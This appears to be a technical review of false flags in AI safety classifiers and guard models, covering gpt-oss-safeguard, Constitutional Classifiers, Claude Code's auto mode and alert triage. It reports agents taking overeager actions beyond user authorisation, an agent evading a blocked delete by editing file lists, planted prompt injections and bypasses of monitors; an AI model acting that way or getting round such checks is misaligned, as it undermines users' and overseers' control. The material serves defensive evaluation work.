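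All these methods score altered text, which may be unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Deleting "ignore" from "Can I ignore this warning?" leaves "Can I this warning?", and part of its low score could come from the broken grammar. Deleting "not" from "do not ignore the warning" reverses the meaning. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) describes an open-source attribution tool that lets users group words and choose their replacements so that the altered text stays natural. An analyst could replace "ignore" with "fix" and see whether the score still falls.

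Gradient-based methods leave the text intact and calculate how quickly the score would change if the numbers representing a token changed slightly. They are fast because one backward pass through the model covers every token, but they require access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted scanner don't have. A simple gradient can also be close to zero for an important word if the classifier is already certain. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by adding up the gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real text.

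Scores for single tokens can be hard to read. *ICX360* (2025), a paper on another explanation toolkit, points out that one word often gets several scores. For an encoded string, it makes more sense to delete the whole string and score the text again.

### Attribution on safety classifiers

Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, applied LIME and Shapley values to classifiers that detect unsafe prompts. To get reference words, they asked GPT-4o-mini which words made each prompt safe and which made it unsafe. They kept its answers only if it rejected the question that contradicted the prompt's known label. They also trained their own classifier, LEG, to highlight unsafe words while it judged the prompt. The table gives each method's F1 score for finding the reference words with the larger versions of the classifiers.

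| Test set | LIME | Shapley values | LEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 31.7% | 45.9% | 79.6% |
| WildGuardMix | 33.4% | 39.9% | 75.8% |
| ToxicChat | 17.7% | 21.5% | 66.0% |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that attribution after the fact is less effective. But LEG was trained on labels that GPT-4o-mini made in the same way as the test labels, while LIME and Shapley values did not use such labels. The scores also measure agreement with the words a sensible reader would pick, which can differ from the words the classifier relied on. If a classifier wrongly flags a question because of the word "ignore", an analyst investigating the flag needs the attribution to point to "ignore". The test would mark that answer wrong because no sensible reader would call the word unsafe.

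In their other test, which comes closer to what she needs, they masked the words LEG had highlighted and measured how well it still detected unsafe prompts. On AEGIS2.0, its F1 score fell from 87.8% to 66.1% with one word masked and to 37.8% with three, so the verdicts did depend on those words. On WildGuardMix, masking three words lowered the score only from 88.0% to 77.7%, which suggests that LEG's verdicts often depended on the rest of the prompt as well. They compared these scores with those for intact prompts, not prompts with three random words masked, so damage to the text may account for some of the drop.

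*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) reports that a method based on Shapley values could find the harmful request inside a long jailbreak prompt that a defence had correctly flagged. A false flag may have no such passage and may instead result from small contributions by many harmless words.

### gpt-oss-safeguard: a policy in, a verdict and reasons out

Attribution can point to a phrase but can't identify the rule that the phrase broke, because an ordinary classifier is trained on labelled examples, not on the rules themselves. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released on 29 October 2025, instead reads a company's written policy together with the text to check, reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a verdict (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). A company can change the policy without retraining the model. Anyone can download the model, in sizes of about 120 billion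 and 20 billion parameters.

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria and a few borderline examples. A company using the model can ask it to answer with a bare 0 or 1, the number of the broken rule, or the rule with a confidence level and a short rationale. The model's longer reasoning appears in a separate channel.

Suppose a policy for incoming email has a rule, E1, against instructions to the assistant and an exception, E2, for attacks quoted in security reports. The guard model flags an incident report under E1 and gives as its reason an instruction to forward the inbox. The analyst can find that instruction, see that it is quoted and conclude that the model failed to apply E2.

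OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the models with others on three tests.

| Model | Several policies at once, all correct | OpenAI moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (OpenAI's internal model) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
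| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b (before the extra training) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

An answer counts as correct only if the model is right about every policy, so its accuracy on individual policies is higher than 46.3%. With ten policies and independent errors, for example, 92.6% accuracy on each would give the same result. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used. It also gives no false-positive rates, so a company can't work out from these figures how many false flags to expect.

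OpenAI says that gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples, and that it takes a lot of time and computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI used up to 16% of its total computing power on this kind of safety reasoning. It advises companies to send gpt-oss-safeguard only content already picked out by a classifier that needs less computing power. It also found that adding more policies to one prompt makes the model slightly less accurate.

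### Independent tests of the named rule

A company that relies on the cited rule needs to know how often the model cites the right one. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if it listed exactly the rules the conversation broke, about six on average.

| Model and method | Independent rules | Rules with exceptions and conditions | The same in an invented framework |
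|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

The drop from 38.6% to 2.0% makes false flags harder to investigate, since a harmless incident report often depends on an exception such as E2. Asking about one rule at a time restores most of the accuracy, but a policy with exceptions had about 29 rules, so each conversation would need about 29 runs.

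The researchers also found that many models, including GPT-5.5, made errors because they matched keywords without checking who was speaking or whether the statement was negated. GPT-5.5 sometimes concluded that the chatbot endorsed a view it had only reported or denied. A guard model that can read a whole policy can therefore still make the same kinds of mistakes as a word filter and cite a rule to justify them.

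The test is harder than applying most companies' policies would be. The exceptions and conditions alone added about 1,200 tokens, while OpenAI recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens. Language models also wrote the conversations, rules and labels, although experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels in a sample they reviewed.

*SafePro* (2026) tests the detection of unsafe instructions to agents doing professional work. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's guard model, given a custom policy, had a detection accuracy of 50.5%, compared with 10.9% for Qwen3Guard, which has a fixed policy. This supports OpenAI's case for custom policies but provides little evidence about false flags.

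Newer models also sometimes cite the wrong rules. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents an eight-billion-parameter guard model that takes a user's policy. The model identified broken rules better than GPT-5.2 on the AdaptiveSafety test set, where only 44% of the rules GPT-5.2 cited were correct, compared with 89% on another test set, DynaBench. Because accuracy can vary this much between test sets, a company should measure it on its own policy.

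### Whether the reasons explain the verdict

The OpenAI guide says that gpt-oss-safeguard will "tell you why it made the decision it made". This is a stronger claim than saying the reasons are sensible, because the reasons must reflect what the verdict depended on. Researchers call such explanations faithful. *RFEval* (2026) requires that a faithful explanation's reasoning and answer take the same position, and that changing the reasoning can change what follows.

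OpenAI is more cautious in its technical report than in its guide. It didn't train the models directly on what their reasoning should look like, and it warns that the reasoning can contain hallucinated content, including language that doesn't match the policy. The model writes its answer in order, and in the guide's sample output the short rationale comes after the verdict, so the rationale can't have influenced the verdict. The longer reasoning comes before the verdict and could have influenced it, so it is the part that a company should keep in its logs.

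Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, tested guard models that reason before they judge. When the models wrote new reasoning for the same text, the majority verdict changed for only 5.08% of inputs. Na also trained a simple probe to read the verdict from one model's internal signals. The probe's confidence that the text was harmful was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the verdict. Na infers that the verdict was already set and that the reasoning only justified it.

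The stable verdicts are weak evidence by themselves, because good reasoning should also reach the same answer each time, even by different routes. The probe is better evidence, but it shows only that a verdict was readable early, not that the reasoning could no longer change it.

Training comparisons support the same conclusion. Na trained one model on the same data with and without reasoning, and its average F1 score was 81.35% with reasoning and 81.42% without. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, found that adding simple reasoning to ordinary training lowered the F1 score in all nine comparisons. The version with reasoning did better in seven of the nine when its training method gave more weight to the verdict, but those comparisons changed the training method as well as adding reasoning.

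Reasoning can also make false flags harder to control. When Na set thresholds for a false-positive rate of 1%, the reasoning model caught 10.1% of harmful text, while a smaller classifier without reasoning caught 44.8%. The reasoning model's scores cluster near 0 and 1, which leaves an operator little room to adjust the threshold. The two models have different designs, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the gap.

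Other evidence suggests that written reasons can affect a verdict. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) studied a fact-checking model that can fill in parts of a text in any order. The model settled on a verdict early but still relied on its written reasons. When the researchers gave it corrupted justifications and let it fill in only the verdict, its accuracy fell sharply, to 57.3%. Zhang, He and colleagues found that more reasoning hardly helped GPT-5.5 with independent rules but helped considerably with exceptions and unfamiliar frameworks.

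These results are consistent with each other if reasoning matters mainly for complicated policies. Na tested familiar categories of harm, which a model may recognise without reasoning, and he expects reasoning to help with policies that take several steps to apply. If so, gpt-oss-safeguard's reasons would be more faithful for a policy with exceptions than for a simple ban on threats. This is a guess, because none of these studies tested whether that model's reasons are faithful.

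### Asking for the change that would avoid the flag

An analyst can test a model's explanation more directly by asking the model what edit would have changed its verdict, then making that edit and running the model again. If the flag disappears, the edit removed something the verdict depended on. If the flag stays, the explanation was wrong or incomplete.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often propose edits that change their decisions. Prompting a model to base its edits on a rationale made the edits smaller and closer to human explanations, but less faithful. An explanation that reads better may therefore be less reliable for finding the cause of a decision.

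Analysts can do a similar check with quoted phrases. ARBITER, the guard model of Islam and colleagues, generates an argument for the most plausible harmless reading of a prompt, then one for the most plausible harmful reading, and compares them. When it flags a prompt, it lists the words it relied on, and the analyst can delete them to see whether the verdict changes. The argument for the harmless reading may also include the legitimate explanation that she would otherwise have to find herself.

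### Accuracy, confidence and reasons that can be checked

A faithful explanation still might not improve an analyst's decisions. The studies by Na and OpenAI tested models, but not the people who read the models' reasons. Moosmann and colleagues tested analysts, but didn't compare alarms with and without written reasons.

A company can run the missing experiment by giving reviewers the same flags with and without reasons. It should count correct decisions rather than agreement with the scanner, which can be misleading. In the following invented result, 20 of 100 flags are correct.

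| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags confirmed | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| False flags confirmed | 16 of 80 | 32 of 80 |
| Decisions that agree with the scanner | 32 | 51 |
| Decisions that are right | 80 | 67 |

When given the reasons, reviewers confirmed three more real problems but also accepted 16 more false ones. This is a particular danger for content scanners because most of their flags can be false, and a guard model will write reasons for the false flags too. *RealGuard* (2026) gives an example in which a guard's rationale supported the wrong label.

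Defenders of written reasons can reply that an unfaithful reason is still useful if the analyst can check it. If a guard model cites rule E1 and writes that an email contains an order for the assistant to forward the inbox, the analyst can look for the order and read the rule. If the order is there and no exception applies, the flag is correct, however the model arrived at it. Na accepts that an auditable rationale has value even when it doesn't affect the verdict. He suggests using a fast classifier for the verdict and generating a rationale only when someone asks for one. Only the company's analysts should see the rationale, since it could also help an attacker.

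The reply holds for deciding whether a flag is correct, provided the analyst also looks for what the reason leaves out, such as the introduction that identifies the email as evidence, but not for preventing the next false flag. Suppose the model cites the order to forward the inbox, and the company rewrites E2 to say more clearly that quoted orders are allowed. If the model had actually reacted to the word "ignore" elsewhere in the report, it will flag the next report too. If the company had deleted the quoted order and run the model again before rewriting the policy, it would have seen that the flag didn't depend on that order.

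## Two-stage checking: Constitutional Classifiers and Claude Code's auto mode

OpenAI advises companies to put a classifier that uses less compute in front of gpt-oss-safeguard, an arrangement engineers call a cascade. The first stage checks everything, the slower second stage checks only what the first one flags, and the application acts on an item only if the second stage also flags it.

OpenAI's monitor for Codex used this design at launch. Anthropic has published error rates for two of its own cascades. Constitutional Classifiers check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and auto mode checks the actions of the coding agent Claude Code.

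### How the rates combine

A harmless item becomes a false flag only if both stages flag it. Let f₁ be the share of harmless items that the first stage flags and f₂ the share of those that the second stage also flags. Let r₁ and r₂ be the same shares for harmful items. Then:

false-positive rate = f₁ × f₂

recall = r₁ × r₂

If the first stage flags 5% of harmless items and the second also flags 2% of those, the combined false-positive rate is 0.1%. If the first stage flags 95% of harmful items and the second also flags 90% of those, the combined recall is 85.5%. The table applies these rates to a million exchanges, of which 0.1% are harmful.

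| | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| Both stages | 855 | 999 | 46% |

The second stage removes 98% of the false flags but also drops 95 correct ones. It can't catch the 50 harmful exchanges that the first stage missed, because it never receives them. It checks only 50,900 exchanges, so if each of its checks costs ten times as much as a first-stage check, the two stages together cost about 15% of what it would cost to run the second stage on all the traffic.

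The second stage's rates must be measured on items that the first stage has flagged. Suppose a vendor's test finds that the second stage wrongly flags 2% of ordinary harmless text. Those errors may fall on the same texts that fool the first stage, such as quoted phishing emails. If they all do, the second stage will keep 40% of the false flags it receives, and the combined false-positive rate will be 2% instead of 0.1%. On the million exchanges, that is about 20,000 false flags instead of 1,000.

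Recall is much less sensitive to this overlap. If the two stages catch 95% and 90% of harmful items when tested separately, together they must catch between 85% and 90%. A company that multiplies two published rates may therefore estimate recall almost correctly but misjudge its analysts' workload by a factor of twenty. To avoid this error, it can run the first stage on its own traffic, have people label a sample of what it flags, and test the second stage on that sample.

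### From separate classifiers to whole exchanges

Anthropic's early prototype of Constitutional Classifiers refused too many harmless requests to be practical. For the 2025 version, its researchers recalibrated the thresholds and expanded the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version caused about 19 more refusals in 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

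That version had one classifier for prompts and another for responses, and the second judged each response without the prompt. In January 2026 Anthropic's researchers described a successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt and then checks the response in that context as the model writes it. The paper compares four systems, each cheaper or harder to bypass than the first:

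| System | Cost compared with the first system | Serious bypasses found by testers | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and exchange classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

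Reading the prompt and response together was associated with about half as many refusals and half the rate of bypasses. The first two systems guarded different Claude models, so a change in traffic could explain part of the drop in refusals. Two bypasses are also too few to estimate a precise rate.

In the plain cascade, the first stage checked all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the second. A first-stage check used about a third as much compute as a second-stage check, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total (33 units for every 10 used by the second), and further savings had to come mainly from there.

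### Probes on the model's activations

The first stage adds almost no computation because it reuses activations, the long lists of numbers that the language model already computes for every token it reads or writes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a raw score, which a standard formula converts into a probability between 0 and 1. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion.

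The researchers averaged the raw scores over 16 neighbouring tokens during training, and the live system uses a running average, so that one odd token doesn't flag a whole response. Like SingProbe's developers, they also weighted the training loss more heavily where the probe confidently flagged harmless text.

From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the finished system on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a shadow deployment, which records verdicts without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which dismissed about 99% of what it received, so the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% for Claude Opus 4.

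The second stage doesn't start afresh, however. It combines the raw scores of the probe and the exchange classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system flags anything above 0, and the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 2. If the classifier gives it −3, the final score is −0.25 and the question passes. If the classifier gives it −2, the final score is 0.2 and the system flags it, although the classifier alone would have let it through. An analyst who saw only the classifier's score wouldn't understand the flag, so the log should contain both scores.

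The researchers combined the probe with a separate classifier because the errors of the two overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers, and the refusal rate in production was higher than with the plain cascade (0.050% against 0.036%). Adding the probe cut computation to about an eighth and made bypasses rarer, but it did not reduce false flags.

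### The drop from 0.38% to 0.05%

Anthropic describes the change since 2025 as an 87% drop in refusals, but this compares two different measurements. The earlier figure, 0.38%, is the increase in refused conversations in a sample of 5,000, while the later one, 0.05%, is the share of all queries flagged in a month of traffic. When the researchers ran their own implementation of the older design in production, it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about 32%.

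Anthropic's summary also calls 0.05% the refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct. The system would refuse about 500 queries in a million, and the published figures don't show how many of those were false positives.

### Approval fatigue in Claude Code

Before auto mode, Claude Code normally asked the user for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention, which Anthropic calls approval fatigue. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic later put the approval rate at 97% and reported that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

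A high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most commands are safe to approve. Anthropic has better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed six that they refused.

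Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This comes closer to measuring fatigue than the studies of security analysts do, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous request at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers also had little reason to be careful, since they weren't working on their own code. The experiment compared how many dangerous commands each side caught but didn't compare how many safe ones each side blocked.

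### What auto mode checks

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 to approve or block actions in the user's place. Tools that only read or search run without a check. Edits to files inside the project also run without one, because the user can review them through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier.

Both stages use the same language model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch. In the first stage, the model answers only yes or no, under instructions to "err on the side of blocking". If it decides to block, it reads the same input again in the second stage and reasons about the action before giving a final verdict. The second stage takes more compute mainly because the model writes out its reasoning.

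The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, such as the exact command. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages, because the agent might argue persuasively that a dangerous action is safe. It also removes the results of tool calls, including files and web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. (A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an injection.)

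In Anthropic's tests, the classifier caught fewer unauthorised actions when its input also included the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest when its input left out those and the user's messages, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The missing results can also make a harmless action look suspicious. If a user asks the agent to cancel her job and the agent looks up the job's number, the classifier receives the cancel command with the number but not the result of the search, so it can't tell whether the agent found the number or invented it. Since August, Anthropic has given the classifier some facts about the agent's environment, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

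### Fewer interruptions and more misses

Anthropic measured each stage on three sets of actions. The "overeager" actions are real cases in which the agent tried to help but did more than the user had authorised.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in Anthropic employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
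| Overeager actions | 52 | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reduced false blocks from about 850 to about 40, keeping about 5% of the first stage's false flags. It kept about 89% of the correct flags on overeager actions, so recall fell from 93.4% for the first stage alone to 83% for the two combined. If one checked action in 1,000 were dangerous and these rates held, precision would rise from 1.1% to 17%.

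The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is uncertain because it represents only nine misses in 52 actions, giving a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is a clear improvement for people who had switched off permission checks but arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

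A false block is less disruptive than a false alert in a security team's queue because the agent receives it first, along with the reason, and looks for a safer way to do the task. Auto mode asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In a session with 200 harmless actions that needed a check, the chance of at least one false block would be about 55% if errors were independent, but the user might never notice it.

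The reason can also help an analyst, who can check it against the command and the user's request because it was written for a particular action. Like other guard models' reasons, though, it may not be what the verdict was based on. A second stage makes flags easier to explain only if it gives reasons, and the one in Constitutional Classifiers gives only a score.

Reading the second stage's dismissals would be an inefficient way to find missed dangerous actions. At the assumed rate of one dangerous action in 1,000, the second stage would dismiss about 81,000 of every million actions checked, and about 100 of those 81,000 would be dangerous.

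Anthropic made all these measurements itself. The August article gives no new false-positive rate, although Anthropic had changed the classifier to catch more attacks. Apollo Research, a safety company that tested auto mode for Anthropic, found that the changes cut the share of its synthetic attacks that got through from 12% to 7%. As evidence that auto mode works without slowing legitimate tasks, the article cites a customer, Gusto, where about 10% of sessions include a block, but that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false ones.

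The 0.4% false-positive rate also depends on which actions Anthropic counted. *SWE-BENIGN* (2026) contains 4,000 harmless actions from real Claude Code sessions, of which only 2,110 would reach the classifier under auto mode's rules. If Anthropic's 10,000 actions had the same mix and included those that skip the classifier, the rate for the actions it checked would be nearly 0.8%.

### Outside tests

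*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as asking the agent to clean up old jobs when some belonged to other people. The study judged 253 actions that changed something.

| Actions | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| The 160 that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |

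The other 93 actions were file edits, which auto mode allows without a check. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the list of files instead. Of the 93 edits, 51 were unsafe, and no improvement to either stage would have caught them.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their miss rate with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets close together. The same caution applies to their 31.9% false-block rate, which comes from 22 wrong blocks among 69 safe actions. Thirteen of the 22 occurred when the agent tried to restart services. They also used a language model to label the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Still, a company whose staff often give vague instructions about shared systems has reason to expect a false-block rate far above 0.4%.

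*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the text of a command contains enough information to decide correctly whether to approve it. For example, `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but a file in the project determines what it deletes. The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroyed something important. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command, but in which the command ran harmless code.

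Auto mode blocked four of the 102 safe twins (3.9%), while 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. On another set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 14.8% with auto mode and 19.7% without any approval. The agent without approval ran in different software, which may account for some of the difference. Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier model with GPT-5.6 Luna, so these figures don't describe the product as Anthropic ships it.

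Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and gives the approving model a short report of what changed. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Wu and colleagues tested the same approving model on the twins with different information:

| Information besides the conversation and command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
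|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The model's prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The prediction made the model better at preventing harm but no better at recognising safe commands. Observing the effects removed nearly all the false blocks and added a median delay of about half a second per allowed command. Caper's designers also built this test. The method works only for effects that stay inside the isolated copy, so it can't undo a message already sent to another company.

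Interactive Claude Code sessions now start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), based on a check of the product on 12 November. An analyst reviewing a command that auto mode blocked will often need more than the command and the stated reason. For `make clean`, the analyst needs the project file that defines what the command deletes, and the classifier may never have received that file.

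## Triage of a flagged event, step by step

An analyst usually needs facts from logs, files and colleagues to close an alert, and is less likely to forget one when working in a fixed order. The event in this section is invented.

A developer asks a coding assistant to write setup instructions for his team's test environment. The assistant reads several project files and writes a response of about 6,000 words, which includes one line of encoded configuration:

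`aG9zdD10ZXN0ZGI7dXNlcj1yZXBvcnRzO3Bhc3N3b3JkPWNoYW5nZW1l`

A secret scanner checks the response and raises an alert headed "leaked secret". The scanner doesn't block anything, so the developer has already received the text.

### From the alert to the exact string

The analyst starts with the scanner's name, version and settings. The log shows that a Base64 entropy rule fired because the string scored 4.79 bits, above the limit of 4.5. The scanner therefore flagged the string for apparent randomness, not for matching a known key format. She notes the version because an update could change the rule and make the flag impossible to reproduce.

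Next she searches the developer's messages, then the files and tool results that the assistant read, to find where the string came from. The model copied it from a file called `test.env`. If she had found it nowhere, the model might have invented or memorised it. *The Microsoft Defender for AI Alerts* (anas_hadidi, 2025), a Microsoft blog post, explains that credentials can reach a response from training data or from tools and memory that the model consults. A password from training data would be more worrying, because other users could receive it too.

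She then isolates the span, characters 18,204 to 18,259 of the response, and runs the rule on those 56 characters alone to confirm that they cause the flag. With a trained classifier, she would need an attribution method for this step.

She decodes a copy of the string with a tool on her own computer. A public decoding website would give a possible password to a stranger. She treats the output as plain text, so she doesn't run it or open any links in it, and she limits its size because compressed data can expand enormously. The result is:

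`host=testdb;user=reports;password=changeme`

The output is readable, so the decoding is almost certainly right. The password looks like a placeholder, but some systems do use such passwords. She asks the owner rather than trying to log in, since she may not have permission and her attempt would add a confusing entry to the database's records.

The text around the string describes a test database's settings, and the developer is on the team that runs it. The owner confirms that the password works. The database contains only made-up records and accepts connections only from the team's computers.

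Finally, she checks what happened after the response. The developer pasted the instructions into an internal wiki, the assistant took no further action, and the database's logs show no unfamiliar logins.

If the password had opened a live customer database, she should have asked the owner to replace it before she investigated further, because a thief could use it within minutes.

In the announcement of its playbook for investigating AI activity, Microsoft (2026) recommends a different order. Investigators first establish who used which service and when, then what data the system accessed, and then assess the alert itself. That order suits a suspected intrusion, where one alert may reflect only a small part of what happened. For a probable false flag, checking the rule first takes a minute and may fully explain the alert.

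### The verdict and the correction

The same string could lead to any of four verdicts, depending on facts that it doesn't contain.

| Verdict | What the analyst would have found | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| True | The password opens a live customer database | Replace it, check the database's logs for misuse, and remove it from the file and the wiki |
| Benign trigger | The password works, but the team shares it deliberately and it opens only test data | Close with a note and, if the flag keeps returning, add a narrow exception that expires |
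| Detector error | The string is a checksum, or a sample password that opens nothing | Adjust or retrain the detector and add the string to its test set |
| Policy too broad | The company allows test passwords in project files, but the rule covers them anyway | Narrow the rule and leave the detector alone |

This company wants to know about every working password, so the analyst records the event as a benign trigger. If the owner had not replied, the analyst should have left the case open with a deadline, because a guess would have distorted the company's false-alert figures.

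Her finished record contains enough for a colleague to check the decision:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scanner | Secret scanner 2.3, Base64 entropy rule, limit 4.5 |
| Score | 4.79 bits |
| Source | `test.env`, copied into the response by the model |
| Span | Characters 18,204 to 18,259 |
| Decoded content | Login for the test database (password left out) |
| User | Developer on the team that owns the database |
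| Aftermath | Text copied to an internal wiki; no unfamiliar logins |
| Verdict | Benign trigger, confirmed by the database's owner |
| Correction | Exception for this string in this file for 90 days |

### What Microsoft Defender supplies

Microsoft Defender for Cloud monitors AI applications on the Azure cloud platform and sends alerts to a company's security team. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* lists an alert for credentials in a model's response, called "Detected credential theft attempts on an Azure AI model deployment". If Defender had recognised the password in the setup guide, the analyst would have received this alert even though nobody had tried to steal anything.

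Microsoft's documentation answers some of her questions about such an alert and leaves others open.

| Question | Evidence Microsoft describes | What the analyst may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| What fired? | Alert name, description, severity and likely attack tactics | The rule, detector version, score and threshold |
| Which text? | Suspicious segments of the prompt or response, if the company has switched this on | The segment's position and the rest of the conversation |
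| Who was involved? | User ID, IP address and application name, if the application sends them | The user's role and reason for the request |
| Where did the text come from? | Traces of the origin of retrieved data | Whether the model copied, memorised or invented the string |
| What happened next? | Related alerts and incidents in Defender's wider security portal | Whether the password works and whether anyone used it |

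The right-hand column lists details that these descriptions don't mention, and the full alert record may contain some of them.

The segments depend on a setting called user prompt evidence, according to Microsoft's *Enable threat protection for AI services*. The user's details depend on the application's developers adding them. Microsoft says in its instructions that every field is optional and that a request still succeeds if a developer misspells a field's name. A company could therefore believe for months that its alerts will identify users and discover the mistake only during an investigation. Sending a harmless test event and reading the alert would reveal the mistake earlier.

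Some alerts give more detail about the source than others. Microsoft has separate alerts for phishing links in a user's prompt, in a model's response and in the output of an agent's tool, and another for links whose origin is unclear. It describes only one alert for credentials in responses. When the system detects a jailbreak attempt but doesn't block it, the alert gives two possible reasons, the company's filter settings or low confidence. The analyst has to check the settings to find out which applies.

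The blog post's advice on the credential alert assumes a real leak. The post recommends removing credentials from training data, filtering responses, limiting the system's access to secrets and defending against prompt injection. None of these would help her decide whether the string was a secret.

### Amazon's trace and detect-only checks

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a scanner called Bedrock Guardrails, which can block or mask content, or only report it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls the last option detect mode and recommends using it to find false positives before blocking anything. The sample trace in that guide reports violent content with these values:

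- confidence: LOW
- filter strength: HIGH
- action: NONE

At high strength, the filter would block even content that it flags with low confidence. The analyst can therefore tell from the trace that the setting would have caused the block, which Microsoft's description of the unblocked jailbreak attempt does not make clear. She could lower the strength and test the same text again. A trace can also include the model's output and a reason for the action, but both fields are optional in AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment*.

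AWS added a second option in June 2026, according to its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). A developer can run individual checks at any step of an agent's work, such as after a tool returns a result. These checks give scores between 0 and 1 and never block anything, so the application has to apply its own threshold.

AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* lists the fields in the reply. For sensitive information, the fields include the message and the start and end of the match, so the analyst would not have had to search for the span. For harmful content and prompt attacks, they include only a category and a score, so an analyst with a flagged 10,000-word report would still have to find the responsible passage.

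The newer option also needs no stored configuration. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* presents this as an advantage because developers have no guardrail IDs or versions to track. But it also means the analyst can't use an ID to look up the settings later, so the application should log which checks it ran, on what text and with what threshold.

### Severity and duplicates

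The score of 4.79 bits does not measure how much damage a leak could do. The analyst should treat a key to the company's payment system as urgent even if the scanner's confidence is low, but can leave a famous injection text on a training slide for later even if the classifier scores it at 0.98. To set the severity, the analyst should ask what someone could do with the text, who has received it and whether the company can undo the harm.

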